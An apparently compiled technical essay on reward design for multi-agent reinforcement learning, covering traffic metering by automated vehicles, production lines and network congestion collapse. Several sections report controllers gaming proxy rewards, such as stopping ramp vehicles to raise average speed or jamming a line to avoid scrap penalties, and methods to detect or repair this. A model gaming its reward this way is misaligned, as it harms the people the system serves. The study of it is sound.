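Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, tested whether automated vehicles could meter traffic without traffic lights. They simulated a simplified stretch of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, with 4 lanes narrowing to 2 and then 1 instead of the real bridge's 15, 8 and 5. With only human drivers, the model stayed uncongested at inflows below 2,300 vehicles an hour and almost always became congested above 2,500. Once it was congested, outflow dropped to about 1,550 vehicles an hour, and the queue did not clear until inflow had been low for a long time.

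The automated vehicles controlled only their own acceleration on the approach to the bottleneck. They all used the same neural network, but each acted on its own observations. Every vehicle received the same global reward, which was the number of vehicles that had left the road in the last time step, divided by a constant.

This reward measures throughput directly, but it is hard to learn from. A vehicle's decision to enter the bottleneck affects the reward only 20 or more steps later, and many other vehicles also affect that reward. Once the road is congested, a single vehicle that holds back makes almost no difference, so the vehicles may never discover that they could clear the queue by holding back together. Driving straight in also earns a fairly good reward, averaging slightly above 8 in training, compared with about 10 for a good metering policy.

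The abstract reports that throughput rose by 20% when 5% of vehicles were automated and by 33% when 40% were. The detailed results are slightly lower. At an inflow of 3,500 vehicles an hour, vehicles with the fullest sensor data achieved these outflows:

| Share of automated vehicles | Outflow per hour | Gain over 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,817 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,888 | 22% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 28% |
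| 40% | 2,034 | 31% |

Vinitsky and colleagues trained each controller 35 times from different random starting points and kept the best one, so a typical training run may achieve smaller gains than those reported. Most runs found a good policy when 10% of vehicles were automated, but training became very unstable at 40%.

The researchers also simulated a standard traffic-light controller called ALINEA, which adjusts the length of the red phase to keep the number of vehicles in the bottleneck near a target. At a 40% share of traffic, the automated vehicles matched its throughput. At every share, they also did better than a hand-designed version of ALINEA in which automated vehicles waited a calculated time before entering.

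A traffic light can release two vehicles at a time, but an automated vehicle also releases the human drivers queuing behind it. When 5% of vehicles are automated, that is 19 drivers on average, and at 40% it is 1.5. The best waiting time therefore depends on the share of automated vehicles. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a bottleneck that jams when more than 11 vehicles enter. At a 10% share, each automated vehicle and the drivers behind it form a group that averages 10 vehicles, so only one group can go at a time. At 20%, the groups average 5 vehicles and two can go together. A controller trained at 10% was too cautious at 40%, but one trained with random shares let through about 1,850 vehicles an hour at every share.

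Yan and colleagues found similar behaviour on the same lane layout, with 20% automated vehicles and a reward for outflow. At inflows below 2,200 vehicles an hour, where there was no capacity drop, the automated vehicles drove much like human drivers. Above that, they let groups of vehicles through from one lane at a time, instead of alternating between lanes vehicle by vehicle. A simple rule achieved similar throughput at most inflows. Under this rule, an automated vehicle stops near the merge while a human driver is close behind in the other lane, and goes once the vehicle there is also automated. Vinitsky co-authored this study too, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

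### How human drivers respond

In the main Bay Bridge experiments, no vehicle could change lanes. When Vinitsky and colleagues allowed lane changes without retraining the controllers, outflow fell sharply at low shares of automated vehicles. Human drivers avoided the vehicles holding traffic back by moving into whichever lane was flowing. The loss was smaller at higher shares, because another automated vehicle soon reached the front of the queue. The simulator may exaggerate the problem, since its vehicles change lanes instantly. The researchers suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes near the bottleneck, which would be cheap but would add a road rule.

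Ha, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging the Capabilities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allowed lane changes from the start and used a central controller that combined data from all automated vehicles. They reported that a 10% share of automated vehicles could significantly ease a highway bottleneck.

Wang and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion from a mathematical model of a weaving ramp. Drivers passing through either stay in a lane that others use to enter and exit, or move over to the next lane. Human drivers minimise their own delay, while automated vehicles choose lanes to reduce the total delay. As the share of automated vehicles rises, total delay stays constant over some ranges and falls only at certain thresholds. This is probably because human drivers take up the space that automated vehicles leave, until too few human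 drivers remain to cancel out the effect. A small pilot could therefore show no benefit even if a larger fleet would help.

### When agents wait too long

Agents can also learn to hold back too much. Vinitsky and colleagues show how this can happen even when all vehicles share one reward, using an example with two vehicles at a bottleneck. If both go, they cause congestion and the reward is 1. If only one goes, traffic flows freely and the reward is 2. If neither goes, the reward is 0. However, a vehicle normally stops receiving rewards when it leaves the road.

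| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Rewards if payment continues after exit | Rewards if payment stops at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Go | Wait | 2 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Wait | Go | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. If vehicles keep receiving reward after they exit, one vehicle going while the other waits is an equilibrium and the best result for the group. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, since either vehicle would gain 2 by going. If reward stops at exit, a vehicle that goes while the other waits gets nothing, so two waiting vehicles have no reason to move. The best result for the group is still an equilibrium, but only because the vehicle that goes receives 0 whether it goes or waits. In training, vehicles that stay on the road tend to collect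 more reward, which encourages waiting.

One solution is to keep rewarding vehicles after they leave, but they would then be rewarded for many events they had little influence on. Vinitsky and colleagues instead sent each departing vehicle back to the start of the road during training, so that it continued to benefit from good traffic flow. They turned this off for the final tests, in case the vehicles had learned to exploit their return. The example shows that the problem can arise, but not how strongly it would affect the full road.

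Metering also applies to production lines. In one LineFlow task, a source supplies components that expire 35 time units after it prepares them. The source needs about 5.5 units per component and the assembly station about 22, so a source that never pauses fills the queue with components that expire before use. The assembly station must then stop to remove them. Müller and colleagues tested four algorithms, and all four learned to pause the source for about the right time. When the assembly station slowed partway through a run, only an algorithm with a memory of past observations came close to the optimum, scoring 106 out of a possible 115.

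On a more complex line, the agents had to manage workers, components and pauses together, and they learned to stop production. Their reward was the value of finished parts minus the cost of scrap, and early in training the scrap cost far more than the finished parts were worth. The agents sent every component to the first assembly station, which left the second without components, and eventually the whole line jammed. The jammed line produced no parts and no scrap, so the reward was zero, and no agent trained from scratch escaped this state.

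Müller and colleagues overcame this problem by starting with a very low cost for scrap and raising it as the agents improved. The agents then kept the line running at a profit, but the best of them still scored below a hand-written rule that sent components to the emptiest buffers and prioritized stations near the end of the line.

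## How work lost downstream still earns reward

On the bracket line, the first agent's overproduction wasted metal but did not slow the painter. Losing an item late does more harm when that item has used capacity another item needed. This often happens in packet networks, because packets with different destinations share links and routers drop packets they can't forward.

An item lost after stage j has already added j points to the group reward. Suppose a sender earns a point for transmitting a packet, and a router earns another for forwarding it over a busy shared link. The link then has no room for a second packet, so the router drops the second packet. The next router drops the first packet because the onward link is already full. Neither packet arrives, but the sender and the first router keep their points.

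### Bytes sent, carried and delivered

*Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) analyzes a network with two senders and five links. Sender 1's access link can carry 100 kilobits per second (kb/s), and sender 2's can carry 1,000 kb/s. Both feed a shared link of 110 kb/s. From there, sender 1's traffic goes to its receiver over a link of 100 kb/s, and sender 2's over a link of only 10 kb/s. When a link receives more than it can carry, each sender loses the same proportion of its traffic.

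If both senders transmit at full speed, the shared link receives 1,100 kb/s and carries a tenth of it, 10 from sender 1 and 100 from sender 2. Sender 1's 10 kb/s all arrive, but sender 2's last link can carry only 10 of its 100 kb/s, so the network delivers 20 kb/s in total. If sender 2 transmitted at 10 kb/s instead, it would still deliver 10 kb/s, and sender 1 could deliver its full 100.

An engineer can measure this traffic in three ways. Bytes *sent* are what the senders put onto their access links. Bytes *carried* are the traffic on each link, so a byte that crosses three links counts three times in the sum. Bytes *delivered* are what reaches the receivers. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) calls the rate of delivery *goodput* and excludes duplicate packets from it. The table gives all three measures in kb/s and lists the links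 in this order: sender 1's access link, sender 2's access link, shared link, link to receiver 1 and link to receiver 2. The middle row applies the same rule to a rate between Le Boudec's two.

| Sender 2's rate | Sent | Carried on each link | Sum carried | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 100, 10, 110, 100, 10 | 330 | 110 |
| 100 | 200 | 100, 100, 110, 55, 10 | 375 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100, 1,000, 110, 10, 10 | 1,230 | 20 |

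If each link earns a point per kilobit it carries, the group reward almost quadruples from the first row to the last, while goodput falls by 82%. The shared link is full in all three rows, so its reward does not change.

Most of sender 2's losses in the last row do not harm sender 1. Sender 2 loses 900 kb/s before the shared link, and that traffic uses only sender 2's own access link. The other 90 kb/s cross the shared link before the next router drops them, displacing 90 kb/s from sender 1 that would have arrived.

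The ranking reverses here because the access links earn points. If only the last three links earned points, the group reward would be 220, 175 and 130, in the same order as goodput. But this depends on the length of the routes. A packet that crowds out another on the shared link earns a point for each further link it crosses before a router drops it. The other packet would have earned a point for each link left on its way to the receiver. In Le Boudec's network, the first packet earns no further points, and the other would have earned one. If sender 2's packets crossed three more links before the drop, the group reward would be highest in the last row even without points for the access links.

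### Congestion collapse

Congestion collapse occurs when a network does less useful work as its load rises. The first reports date from the mid-1980s, when senders were retransmitting packets that had already arrived or were still in transit. Better timers and congestion control largely solved that problem. Floyd and Fall examined how packets that use up capacity but never reach their destination can also cause collapse.

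Floyd and Fall simulated a network in which two senders shared a 1.5 megabit-per-second (Mb/s) link between two routers. The first sender ran three connections over TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, which slows down when packets are lost. The second sent data at a constant rate over UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't slow down in response to loss. Floyd and Fall raised this rate from run to run, up to 2 Mb/s. The routers forwarded packets in the order they arrived.

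When the UDP receiver had a 10 Mb/s link, increasing UDP traffic displaced TCP traffic. This was unfair to the TCP connections, but the UDP packets that crossed the shared link could still reach the receiver. The researchers then cut the receiver's link to 128 kb/s, about 9% of the shared link's capacity. As the UDP sending rate rose above 128 kb/s, UDP goodput stayed nearly constant while TCP goodput fell roughly linearly.

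In a rough calculation, UDP traffic sent at 1 Mb/s takes up two thirds of the shared link and leaves at most 0.5 Mb/s for TCP. The network then delivers about 0.63 Mb/s, or 42% of what the shared link can carry. At 1.5 Mb/s, the UDP traffic can fill the link by itself, and the network delivers only 0.128 Mb/s.

The shared link stays heavily used throughout because the first router forwards whatever arrives, and the TCP connections use most of the capacity that UDP leaves. The second router drops the surplus UDP packets only after they have crossed the shared link, so an engineer who looked only at that link would see few signs of waste.

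The UDP sender delivers about 128 kb/s whether or not it speeds up. A reward for its own delivered packets would therefore give it little reason to slow down, even though the extra traffic harms the TCP connections. A reward for packets sent would encourage it to speed up.

Fairer routers help only in part, because they limit how much capacity each connection can waste but not how many connections waste it. When the first router gave each of the four connections an equal share, the one UDP connection could use no more than a quarter of the link, and total goodput fell only slightly. But with three UDP connections and one TCP connection, goodput was 35% of the maximum under equal shares, compared with 10% when the router sent packets in order of arrival. The 35% is close to the expected total, which is a quarter of the link for TCP plus the 9% that fits through the slow link.

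Floyd and Fall saw only two ways to prevent this kind of collapse. Senders can slow down when their packets fail to arrive, or the network can refuse packets unless it has room for them along the whole path. *Congestion Control Principles*, published by the Internet standards body IETF, describes the first as critical to keeping the Internet stable.

### Full links in a ring

In Le Boudec's first example, the total traffic carried on all links changes when goodput falls. He also describes a ring of links where that total can stay the same even when goodput falls. Each sender's packets cross two neighbouring links, so every link carries one sender's packets on their first hop and another sender's packets on their second. All links have a capacity of 20 Mb/s, and all senders transmit at the same rate.

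All packets arrive when each sender transmits at 10 Mb/s or less. According to his formula, each sender delivers about 7.6 Mb/s when it transmits at 20 Mb/s, and 2.9 Mb/s when it transmits at 100 Mb/s. Goodput falls because new packets increasingly outnumber those on their second link, and each link drops both kinds in the same proportion. At a sending rate of 100 Mb/s, a link carries about 17.1 Mb/s of new packets and 2.9 Mb/s of packets about to arrive. The total is still 20 Mb/s, so a reward per bit carried would be the same as at a sending rate of 10 Mb/s, even though goodput would be 71% lower. As the sending rate rises further, goodput approaches zero.

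A network can waste its capacity even if it never drops a packet. Floyd and Fall point out that with unlimited buffers, data may wait so long that the user no longer wants it. A designer counting useful deliveries would have to exclude these late packets as well as duplicates.

### The wireless relay chain

In a wireless relay chain, each radio passes packets to the next, and all radios share one channel. Li, Blake and colleagues simulated such chains in *Capacity of Ad Hoc Wireless Networks* (2002), using 2 Mb/s radios running 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi. Headers and control messages reduce a single hop's maximum throughput to about 1.7 Mb/s.

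A longer chain delivers less because nearby radios must take turns. The simulated radios were 200 metres apart, could receive from up to 250 metres away and caused interference up to about 550 metres away. While node 1 transmits to node 2, node 2 can't transmit, and node 3 has to stay silent because its signal would garble what node 2 receives. Node 4 also has to stay silent because it is 400 metres from node 2, which is too far to communicate but close enough to interfere. Node 5 can transmit because it is 600 metres from node 2. At best, every fourth node transmits at the same time, so the ideal end-to-end rate is 1/4 of the single-hop rate, or 0.425 Mb/s. The simulated chains settled at about 0.25 Mb/s, or 1/7 of the single-hop rate.

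The first node causes most of the shortfall. In a chain of seven nodes, three others interfere with node 1, while five interfere with node 3. Node 1 can therefore transmit more often, and it sends packets faster than the next nodes can forward them.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending rate (Mb/s) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Nodes 2 and 3 drop the surplus, so only about 26 of every 48 packets from node 1 reach the end. Transmitting the other 22 keeps the channel busy when other nodes should be forwarding node 1's earlier packets. The 802.11 rule for failed attempts wastes more time, because a node that gets no reply doubles its range of possible waiting times and may still be waiting after the channel is free. For node 1, these unnecessary waits took up 5.4% of the total time.

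The chain could deliver more data if its first node sent more slowly. When Li and colleagues fixed the first node's sending rate in an eight-node chain, throughput peaked at 0.41 Mb/s, close to the ideal, but dropped sharply at slightly higher rates. They also built chains of up to six real radios, and throughput for large packets differed from the simulation by only 6% on average.

If each node earned a point per megabit it sent, node 1 would earn 0.48 points a second at full speed but only 0.41 at the best rate. The group reward would instead rise from 1.88, the sum of the six rates in the table, to 2.46 if all six nodes sent at 0.41 Mb/s, assuming that the seven-node chain can reach the same peak. The group reward therefore probably rises with throughput in this case, and the loss comes from node 1 following its local reward. In Le Boudec's five-link network, by contrast, the group reward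 was higher at the wasteful rate.

Taking turns on the channel still matters in newer wireless networks. *EDRP* (2026), a protocol for spreading data through networks of small sensors, achieved on average 39% higher goodput than four older protocols in field tests. About two thirds of the gain came from a change in how nodes access the channel.

### Delivery in trained networks

Recent studies of learning agents in multi-hop networks often measure the end-to-end result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Routing for Heterogeneous Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2025), for example, takes the end-to-end rate as its objective. *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (2026) uses a separate reward for each routing node and a global reward equal to the megabytes all nodes received in the last time step. Such a count measures goodput only if it excludes duplicates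 and the data that relays receive in transit.

*Learning Decentralized Routing Policies via Graph Attention-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated robots on the Moon that store packets until a link becomes available. The trained agents delivered 5,362 of 5,498 unique packets, or 97.5%. Spray and Wait, an older method that distributes several copies of each packet, delivered 4,278, or 77.8%. Counting all arrivals would have raised its score, because it also delivered up to 424 duplicates. A simple greedy rule performed about as well as the trained agents, but it needed up-to-date information about the whole network.

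High delivery does not show how much capacity the agents used. To find out whether trained relays overload each other as the 802.11 nodes did, researchers would need to record every node's sending rate along with goodput, as Li and colleagues did for their chain.

### When some loss is efficient

Avoiding every loss can leave capacity idle, and many losses do no harm. In *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren call a packet "dead" if a router drops it beyond the sender's access router. They call a dead packet a "zombie" if it also takes capacity from a packet that could have been useful.

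In the first example, two senders share a link that carries 10 packets from each. Sender 2's receiver can take only 2 packets, so the other 8 are dead. Sender 1's receiver can take only 5, so the network would deliver no more if sender 2 slowed down. In the second example, sender 1's receiver can take 20 packets. The 8 dead packets are now zombies, because sender 1 could deliver 18 packets instead of 10 if sender 2 held them back.

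McCullough and colleagues also simulated larger networks in which routers gave each connection no more than its fair share. The senders added redundant data, so receivers could rebuild a file even when many packets were lost. Senders that transmitted 20% more than they were delivering could use new capacity as soon as it became free, and they stayed within about 2% of the best possible total throughput. Even senders that always filled their access links stayed within about 11%. These simulations treat traffic as a steady flow within a single provider's network and leave out delays and queues, so real networks may do worse.

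Overload also does less damage when it is brief. *Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* estimates how much traffic a network could sustain if all senders transmitted at their maximum rate and repaired losses with redundant data. Efficiency stayed above 90% on most network layouts when each sender's maximum rate was between a hundredth and a tenth of link capacity. Feuillet (2010) proved in *On the flow-level stability of data networks without congestion control* that the loss of capacity disappears as the senders' maximum rates approach zero, for lines of links and for trees whose branches merge.

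These results are consistent with Floyd and Fall's. In the "Law of the Jungle" model and Feuillet's, transfers arrive at random and leave once they finish, so an overload can clear if average demand is low enough. Floyd and Fall's UDP senders never finish, and one of them alone could fill the shared link. The network's layout also matters. Feuillet notes that uncontrolled senders on a ring-shaped network can cause collapse at any level of demand.

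Whether a production line should accept some loss depends on what it costs to start an item. Suppose a bracket costs $1 to prepare and earns $10 once it is painted and sold. Preparing one more is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that both the painter would otherwise run out of work and the extra bracket will sell. If the extra bracket also has a 5% chance of displacing another that would have sold, the required chance rises to 15%. Preparing extra brackets soon stops being worthwhile as starting costs rise or a shared stage gets busier.

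Loevenich, Möhlenhof and Lopes (2026), in *Quantifying the Relay-Coverage Trade-off in Mobile Multihop Flooding*, found a similar limit using a recording of 157 moving vehicles. Their simulated network could protect messages against outdated information about which vehicles were in range by using a second relay for the same neighbours or by updating the information more often. The second relay's duplicate transmissions added less overhead than more frequent updates only when each vehicle flooded less than about 100 bits per second of application data. When relay selection used current information, the second relay's benefit for delivery shrank by about three quarters.

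## Average speed against outflow in road traffic

Average speed, a common score for simulated traffic, is a group reward averaged over vehicles. The average ranks joint policies in the same order as the sum only if the number of agents is fixed. But vehicles constantly enter and leave a road, and a controller can influence how many are on it. The controller can raise the average by keeping vehicles off the road, or by stopping a few so that the rest can drive faster.

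### Two measures for an open road

Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, compared average speed with outflow, the number of vehicles that leave the road per unit of time. Suppose an episode lasts T time steps, nₜ vehicles are on the road in step t, and vehicle i drives at speed vᵢₜ. Then

average speed = (1/T) × Σₜ (Σᵢ vᵢₜ / nₜ)

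The fraction is the mean speed of the vehicles on the road in one step, and the outer sum averages it over the episode. If Oₜ vehicles leave in step t, then

outflow = (1/T) × Σₜ Oₜ

Outflow is the road's throughput. A vehicle waiting to enter is not counted in nₜ, so its wait does not lower the average speed. The wait still lowers the outflow, because the vehicle leaves later, or does not leave before the episode ends.

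Average speed can disagree with outflow because it divides by nₜ, the number of vehicles. On a 700-metre road, 10 vehicles at 20 metres per second (m/s) have a higher average speed than 20 vehicles at 15 m/s. But the sum of speeds, which is the total distance all vehicles cover per second, is 200 m/s in the first case and 300 m/s in the second. In steady traffic, dividing this sum by the length of the road gives the outflow, which is about 1,030 vehicles an hour in the first case and 1,540 in the second. If everyone drives the same route, the sum of speeds therefore agrees with outflow in the long run, but the average may not.

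### A merge with 2,200 vehicles an hour

Cui and colleagues simulated a 700-metre main road with a 200-metre on-ramp. The ramp joins the road 100 metres before its end. The planned inflow was 2,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200 on the ramp. One in ten vehicles on the main road was automated, and a central controller set the acceleration of up to five of them at a time. All other vehicles followed a standard model of human driving. When a vehicle merges, those behind it brake, and the braking can grow into stop-and-go waves.

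The researchers compared three rewards. The first came from Flow, a set of benchmark tasks for traffic control. It rose as all vehicles' speeds approached a desired speed, and it included a penalty for automated vehicles that followed too closely. The second was the current average speed, and the third was the number of vehicles leaving in each step. For each reward, they trained three controllers, kept the one with the highest return and ran it in 100 simulations.

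| Reward | Average speed (m/s) | Inflow per hour | Outflow per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 7.27 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Flow | 18.95 | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Average speed | 19.34 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Outflow | 16.21 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

The average-speed reward produced the fastest traffic but the lowest outflow, 11% below that of human drivers alone. The outflow reward raised outflow by 16%. Random differences in arrivals are too small to explain these gaps, although the table covers only one trained controller per reward.

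An automated vehicle can hold back the inflow by slowing down just after it enters. The vehicles ahead then have room to speed up, and the average speed doesn't count the vehicles that can't get in. Dividing outflow by speed gives a rough density of about 20 vehicles per kilometre under the average-speed reward and 31 under the outflow reward. Speed was 19% higher under the average-speed reward, but the road held 36% fewer vehicles, so outflow was 24% lower.

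About 610 vehicles try to enter the road during a 1,000-second episode. If those that find no room wait in line, an estimated 220 are still outside at the end under the average-speed reward, compared with 93 under the outflow reward. The average-speed reward produces the fastest traffic but the longest total journey for the last driver to arrive, who would wait more than nine minutes for a 36-second drive. Under the outflow reward, that driver would wait three minutes for a 43-second drive. With human drivers only, the wait would be about four and a half minutes and the drive a minute and a half.

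The Flow reward also depends on speed, yet it raised outflow above the human level. One reason may be that stopping vehicles to block the entrance lowers this reward more than it lowers the average speed. If 19 of 20 vehicles drive at the desired speed and one stands still, the average speed is 5% below its maximum. The speed term in the Flow reward is 22% below its maximum, because the formula squares each vehicle's shortfall, averages the squares and takes the root.

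### When inflow is fixed

Cui and colleagues note that average speed, outflow and average delay would all rank policies in the same order if inflow were constant. The controller then couldn't raise average speed by keeping vehicles out. Suppose 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds, enter a 700-metre road whatever the controller does. If each takes 40 seconds to cross, there are 20 vehicles on the road, and their average speed is 17.5 m/s. If each takes 80 seconds, there are 40, averaging 8.75 m/s.

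The policy with the 40-second crossing has the higher speed and the shorter delay. It also has a slightly higher outflow over a limited period. If the road starts empty and 500 vehicles enter in the first 1,000 seconds, 480 of them have left by the end of that time, compared with 460 under the slower policy.

This advantage in outflow arises only once, like the output lost while a production line fills a buffer. After ten hours, it is still 20 vehicles out of 18,000. As long as a road can carry its traffic, long-run outflow equals inflow under every policy, whether a crossing takes 40 seconds or 80, so average speed is the more informative measure.

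Total travel time works as an objective whether or not demand exceeds the road's capacity, provided it includes any wait to enter and the controller can't change how many people want to drive. The number of vehicles waiting or driving at any moment equals total arrivals minus total departures up to then. Total travel time is this number added up over the episode, so it is lowest when as many vehicles as possible leave as early as possible.

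### Vehicles that stop

Cui and colleagues also trained automated vehicles that each acted on their own observations, without a central controller. In one version, at every step a vehicle spent on the road, its only reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Outflow fell to 271 vehicles an hour, 17% of the level with human drivers. At some point, an automated vehicle stopped and let the vehicles from the ramp pass at full speed.

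Even the average speed fell under this policy, to 1.54 m/s. But a vehicle keeps collecting reward while it stays on the road, as in the two-vehicle example from the Bay Bridge study. Without discounting, 2,000 steps at an average of 1.54 m/s add up to more than twice as much reward as the 86 steps of a normal crossing at 16.2 m/s. When Cui and colleagues added a bonus for leaving the road, outflow rose to 1,745 vehicles an hour. A penalty for each vehicle's own time on the road, with no shared reward, gave 1,750.

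Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a case in which stopping some vehicles raises the average speed. In their merge task, the automated vehicles came from the ramp. The designer's goal included a short average commute, but the training reward used the average speed of all vehicles instead. Controllers with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the automated vehicles on the ramp. Traffic on the main road then did not have to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the vehicles on the ramp were stuck.

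The stuck vehicles are included in the average speed, unlike the vehicles that couldn't enter Cui and colleagues' road, but the moving vehicles outnumber them. For example, suppose 20 cars must each drive 1,000 metres, and one of them is on the ramp. If that car merges, all 20 drive at 17 m/s and take 59 seconds. If it stops for five minutes instead, the other 19 drive at 20 m/s and take 50 seconds. The average speed during the stop is 19 m/s, which is higher than the 17 m/s with merging, but the average commute increases from 59 seconds to at least 62.5 seconds.

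Average speed and average commute time diverge more the longer a car is stopped. One stopped car can lower the average speed of 20 cars by at most a twentieth, however long it is stopped, but each extra minute adds three seconds to the average commute. Using average speed therefore limits how much harm to one driver can count against the benefit to the others.

The real goal in Pan and colleagues' task combined low commute time with low acceleration, and they did not measure throughput. Outflow might not have fallen much, because traffic on the main road moved faster.

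They tested four proxy rewards for traffic. The one that put too little weight on acceleration did no harm. Of the other three, one put too little weight on lane changes, one replaced commute time with average speed, and one measured speed only near the merge. With each of these, performance on the real goal dropped suddenly once the neural network passed a certain size, so a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Performance on the real goal also fell when the vehicles could choose their acceleration in finer steps, though the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

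Checking whether the proxy correlated with the real goal would have helped in only some cases. The correlation was negative when average speed replaced commute time, but controllers also exploited proxies that had a strong positive correlation with the real goal.

### Detecting the change in behaviour

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could recognise such policies without access to the real goal. In their detection task, Polynomaly, a detector is given one trusted policy that humans have checked and must classify another policy as acceptable or not. Their detectors ran the unknown policy and regularly compared its choice of actions with the trusted policy's in the same situation. Each detector's score was either the mean or the range of these differences over the run.

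A useful detector should score problematic policies higher than acceptable ones. Guessing would correctly order a random pair, one of each kind, 50% of the time. When average speed replaced commute time, the two detectors that used the mean were right only 53% and 55% of the time, while one that used the range was right 71% of the time. But when the reward measured speed only near the merge, the range did worse than the mean, at 57% compared with 75%. The best traffic result was 89%, which the mean-based detectors achieved on a bottleneck task.

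The mean may fail because the policies differ mainly in a few moments around the merge, which have little effect on an average over the whole run. The figures are also rather uncertain because the average-speed test covered 23 policies, 7 of them problematic, and one of the researchers assigned the labels.

These detectors are meant for situations where the real goal is hard to observe. But on a merge, an engineer can detect stopped vehicles directly by counting those waiting on the ramp.

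### The limits of outflow

Rewarding outflow can also lead a controller to sacrifice a few drivers. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour can pass a merge if none join from the ramp, and each vehicle that joins disrupts traffic enough to displace 1.5 vehicles from the main road. If 200 vehicles an hour arrive on the ramp, letting them all in gives an outflow of 1,900, with 1,700 from the main road and 200 from the ramp. Closing the ramp gives 2,000, so a controller that maximises outflow never lets the ramp drivers through.

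Minimising total travel time would not protect ramp drivers either, because the main-road queue grows by 300 vehicles an hour when the ramp is open, while the ramp queue grows by only 200 when it is closed. Maximising the sum of speeds could be even worse for ramp drivers. In Cui and colleagues' network, a vehicle from the main road drives 700 metres and one from the ramp only 300, so a completed main-road trip would count more than twice as much.

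Cui and colleagues mention that minimising the longest delay of any vehicle would prevent this starvation, but they chose to maximise outflow. Without separate counts for each road, their results don't show whether fewer vehicles got through from the ramp when total outflow rose.

Outflow also responds late to what vehicles do near the entrance, as in the Bay Bridge simulation. Cui and colleagues tested this on a one-lane model of Interstate 696 in Michigan, about 8.2 kilometres long. Driving the full length at 17 m/s takes eight minutes, and an episode lasts less than 17 minutes. Vehicles that enter in the last eight minutes therefore add nothing to outflow, however well the controller manages them.

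A controller trained on this whole road with the outflow reward achieved only 367 vehicles an hour, compared with 937 for human drivers. But it had the highest average speed of all the controllers tested on the road, 19.57 m/s, so a designer choosing by speed would have picked the one with the worst outflow. Cui and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the delay, the noise from hundreds of other vehicles and the large number of possible action combinations. They raised outflow to 1,017 vehicles an hour, 9% above the human level, by taking the controller from the short merge and using it only near the junction.

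### Repairing traffic rewards

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learned a correction to add to the designer's reward instead of replacing it. They used Pan and colleagues' merge task, in which the average-speed reward leads automated vehicles to block the ramp.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and records 19 runs of it, along with 19 runs of a reference policy that imitates human driving. A judge picks the better run in each of the 361 pairs, and a neural network learns a correction to the reward that fits these choices. The training formula keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. For the other pairs, it tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one.

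After two rounds on the traffic task, repairing the reward worked about as well as learning one from scratch. In the three other tasks, the method was significantly better than every alternative at some point in training, but in traffic it never was. Still, new policies trained on the repaired traffic reward came close to the best achievable result, even with longer training.

The judge in these experiments was a program that usually picked whichever run did better on the real goal. The results therefore show that the method can repair the reward if the judgements are mostly right. The experiments didn't test whether people watching a busy road would give enough weight to a few cars stuck on the ramp.

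Designers can also add penalties by hand. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) rewards each automated vehicle for its own speed and for the average speed on the whole road segment, but penalises queues and vehicles that remain in the acceleration lane. The second penalty targets the behaviour that Pan and colleagues found. Before weighting, this penalty would be 0.08 halfway along a 100-metre acceleration lane and 0.76 at the end.

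The penalty for queues has a weakness similar to that of average speed. It grows very slowly once a queue is long, so the agents lose almost no additional reward by making more vehicles wait. According to the formula, the penalty before weighting is 0.76 for a queue of 10 vehicles and only 0.90 for a queue of 30.

Ibork and colleagues still measure efficiency by average speed, but they also report the share of ramp vehicles that merge without crashing or stopping at the end of the lane. With their method, increasing automated vehicles from 5% to 60% of traffic raised this share from 16% to 93% and more than doubled average speed. With one of the older methods they tested, in which vehicles only adjust the gaps between them, the same increase raised the share of successful merges from 16% to 59% but lowered average speed by about 5%. Judged by average speed alone, the extra automated vehicles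 would have seemed to make traffic slightly worse.

In *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) use ramp meters and variable speed-limit signs as the agents, rather than vehicles, and give them all one shared reward. A central planner sets the agents' basic commands, and the agents make small adjustments more often. The researchers report that, in simulations based on an 18-kilometre expressway in Changchun, China, this approach performed better than several methods that used only planning or only learning.

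The planner's efficiency term for the main road is total flow divided by total density, which is again an average speed. On its own, this term would reward holding vehicles on the ramps. Ma and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the time vehicles spend queuing there and another for crash risk. They also set a fixed limit on the length of each ramp queue, which protects ramp drivers even if the designer gives the queuing penalty too little weight.

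In the example with 200 ramp vehicles an hour, a ramp with room for 40 would be full after 12 minutes. The meter would then have to let vehicles in as fast as they arrived, and outflow would drop from 2,000 to 1,900 vehicles an hour. If the queue moved in order, no driver would wait much longer than 12 minutes.

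## Side effects between agents and the difference reward

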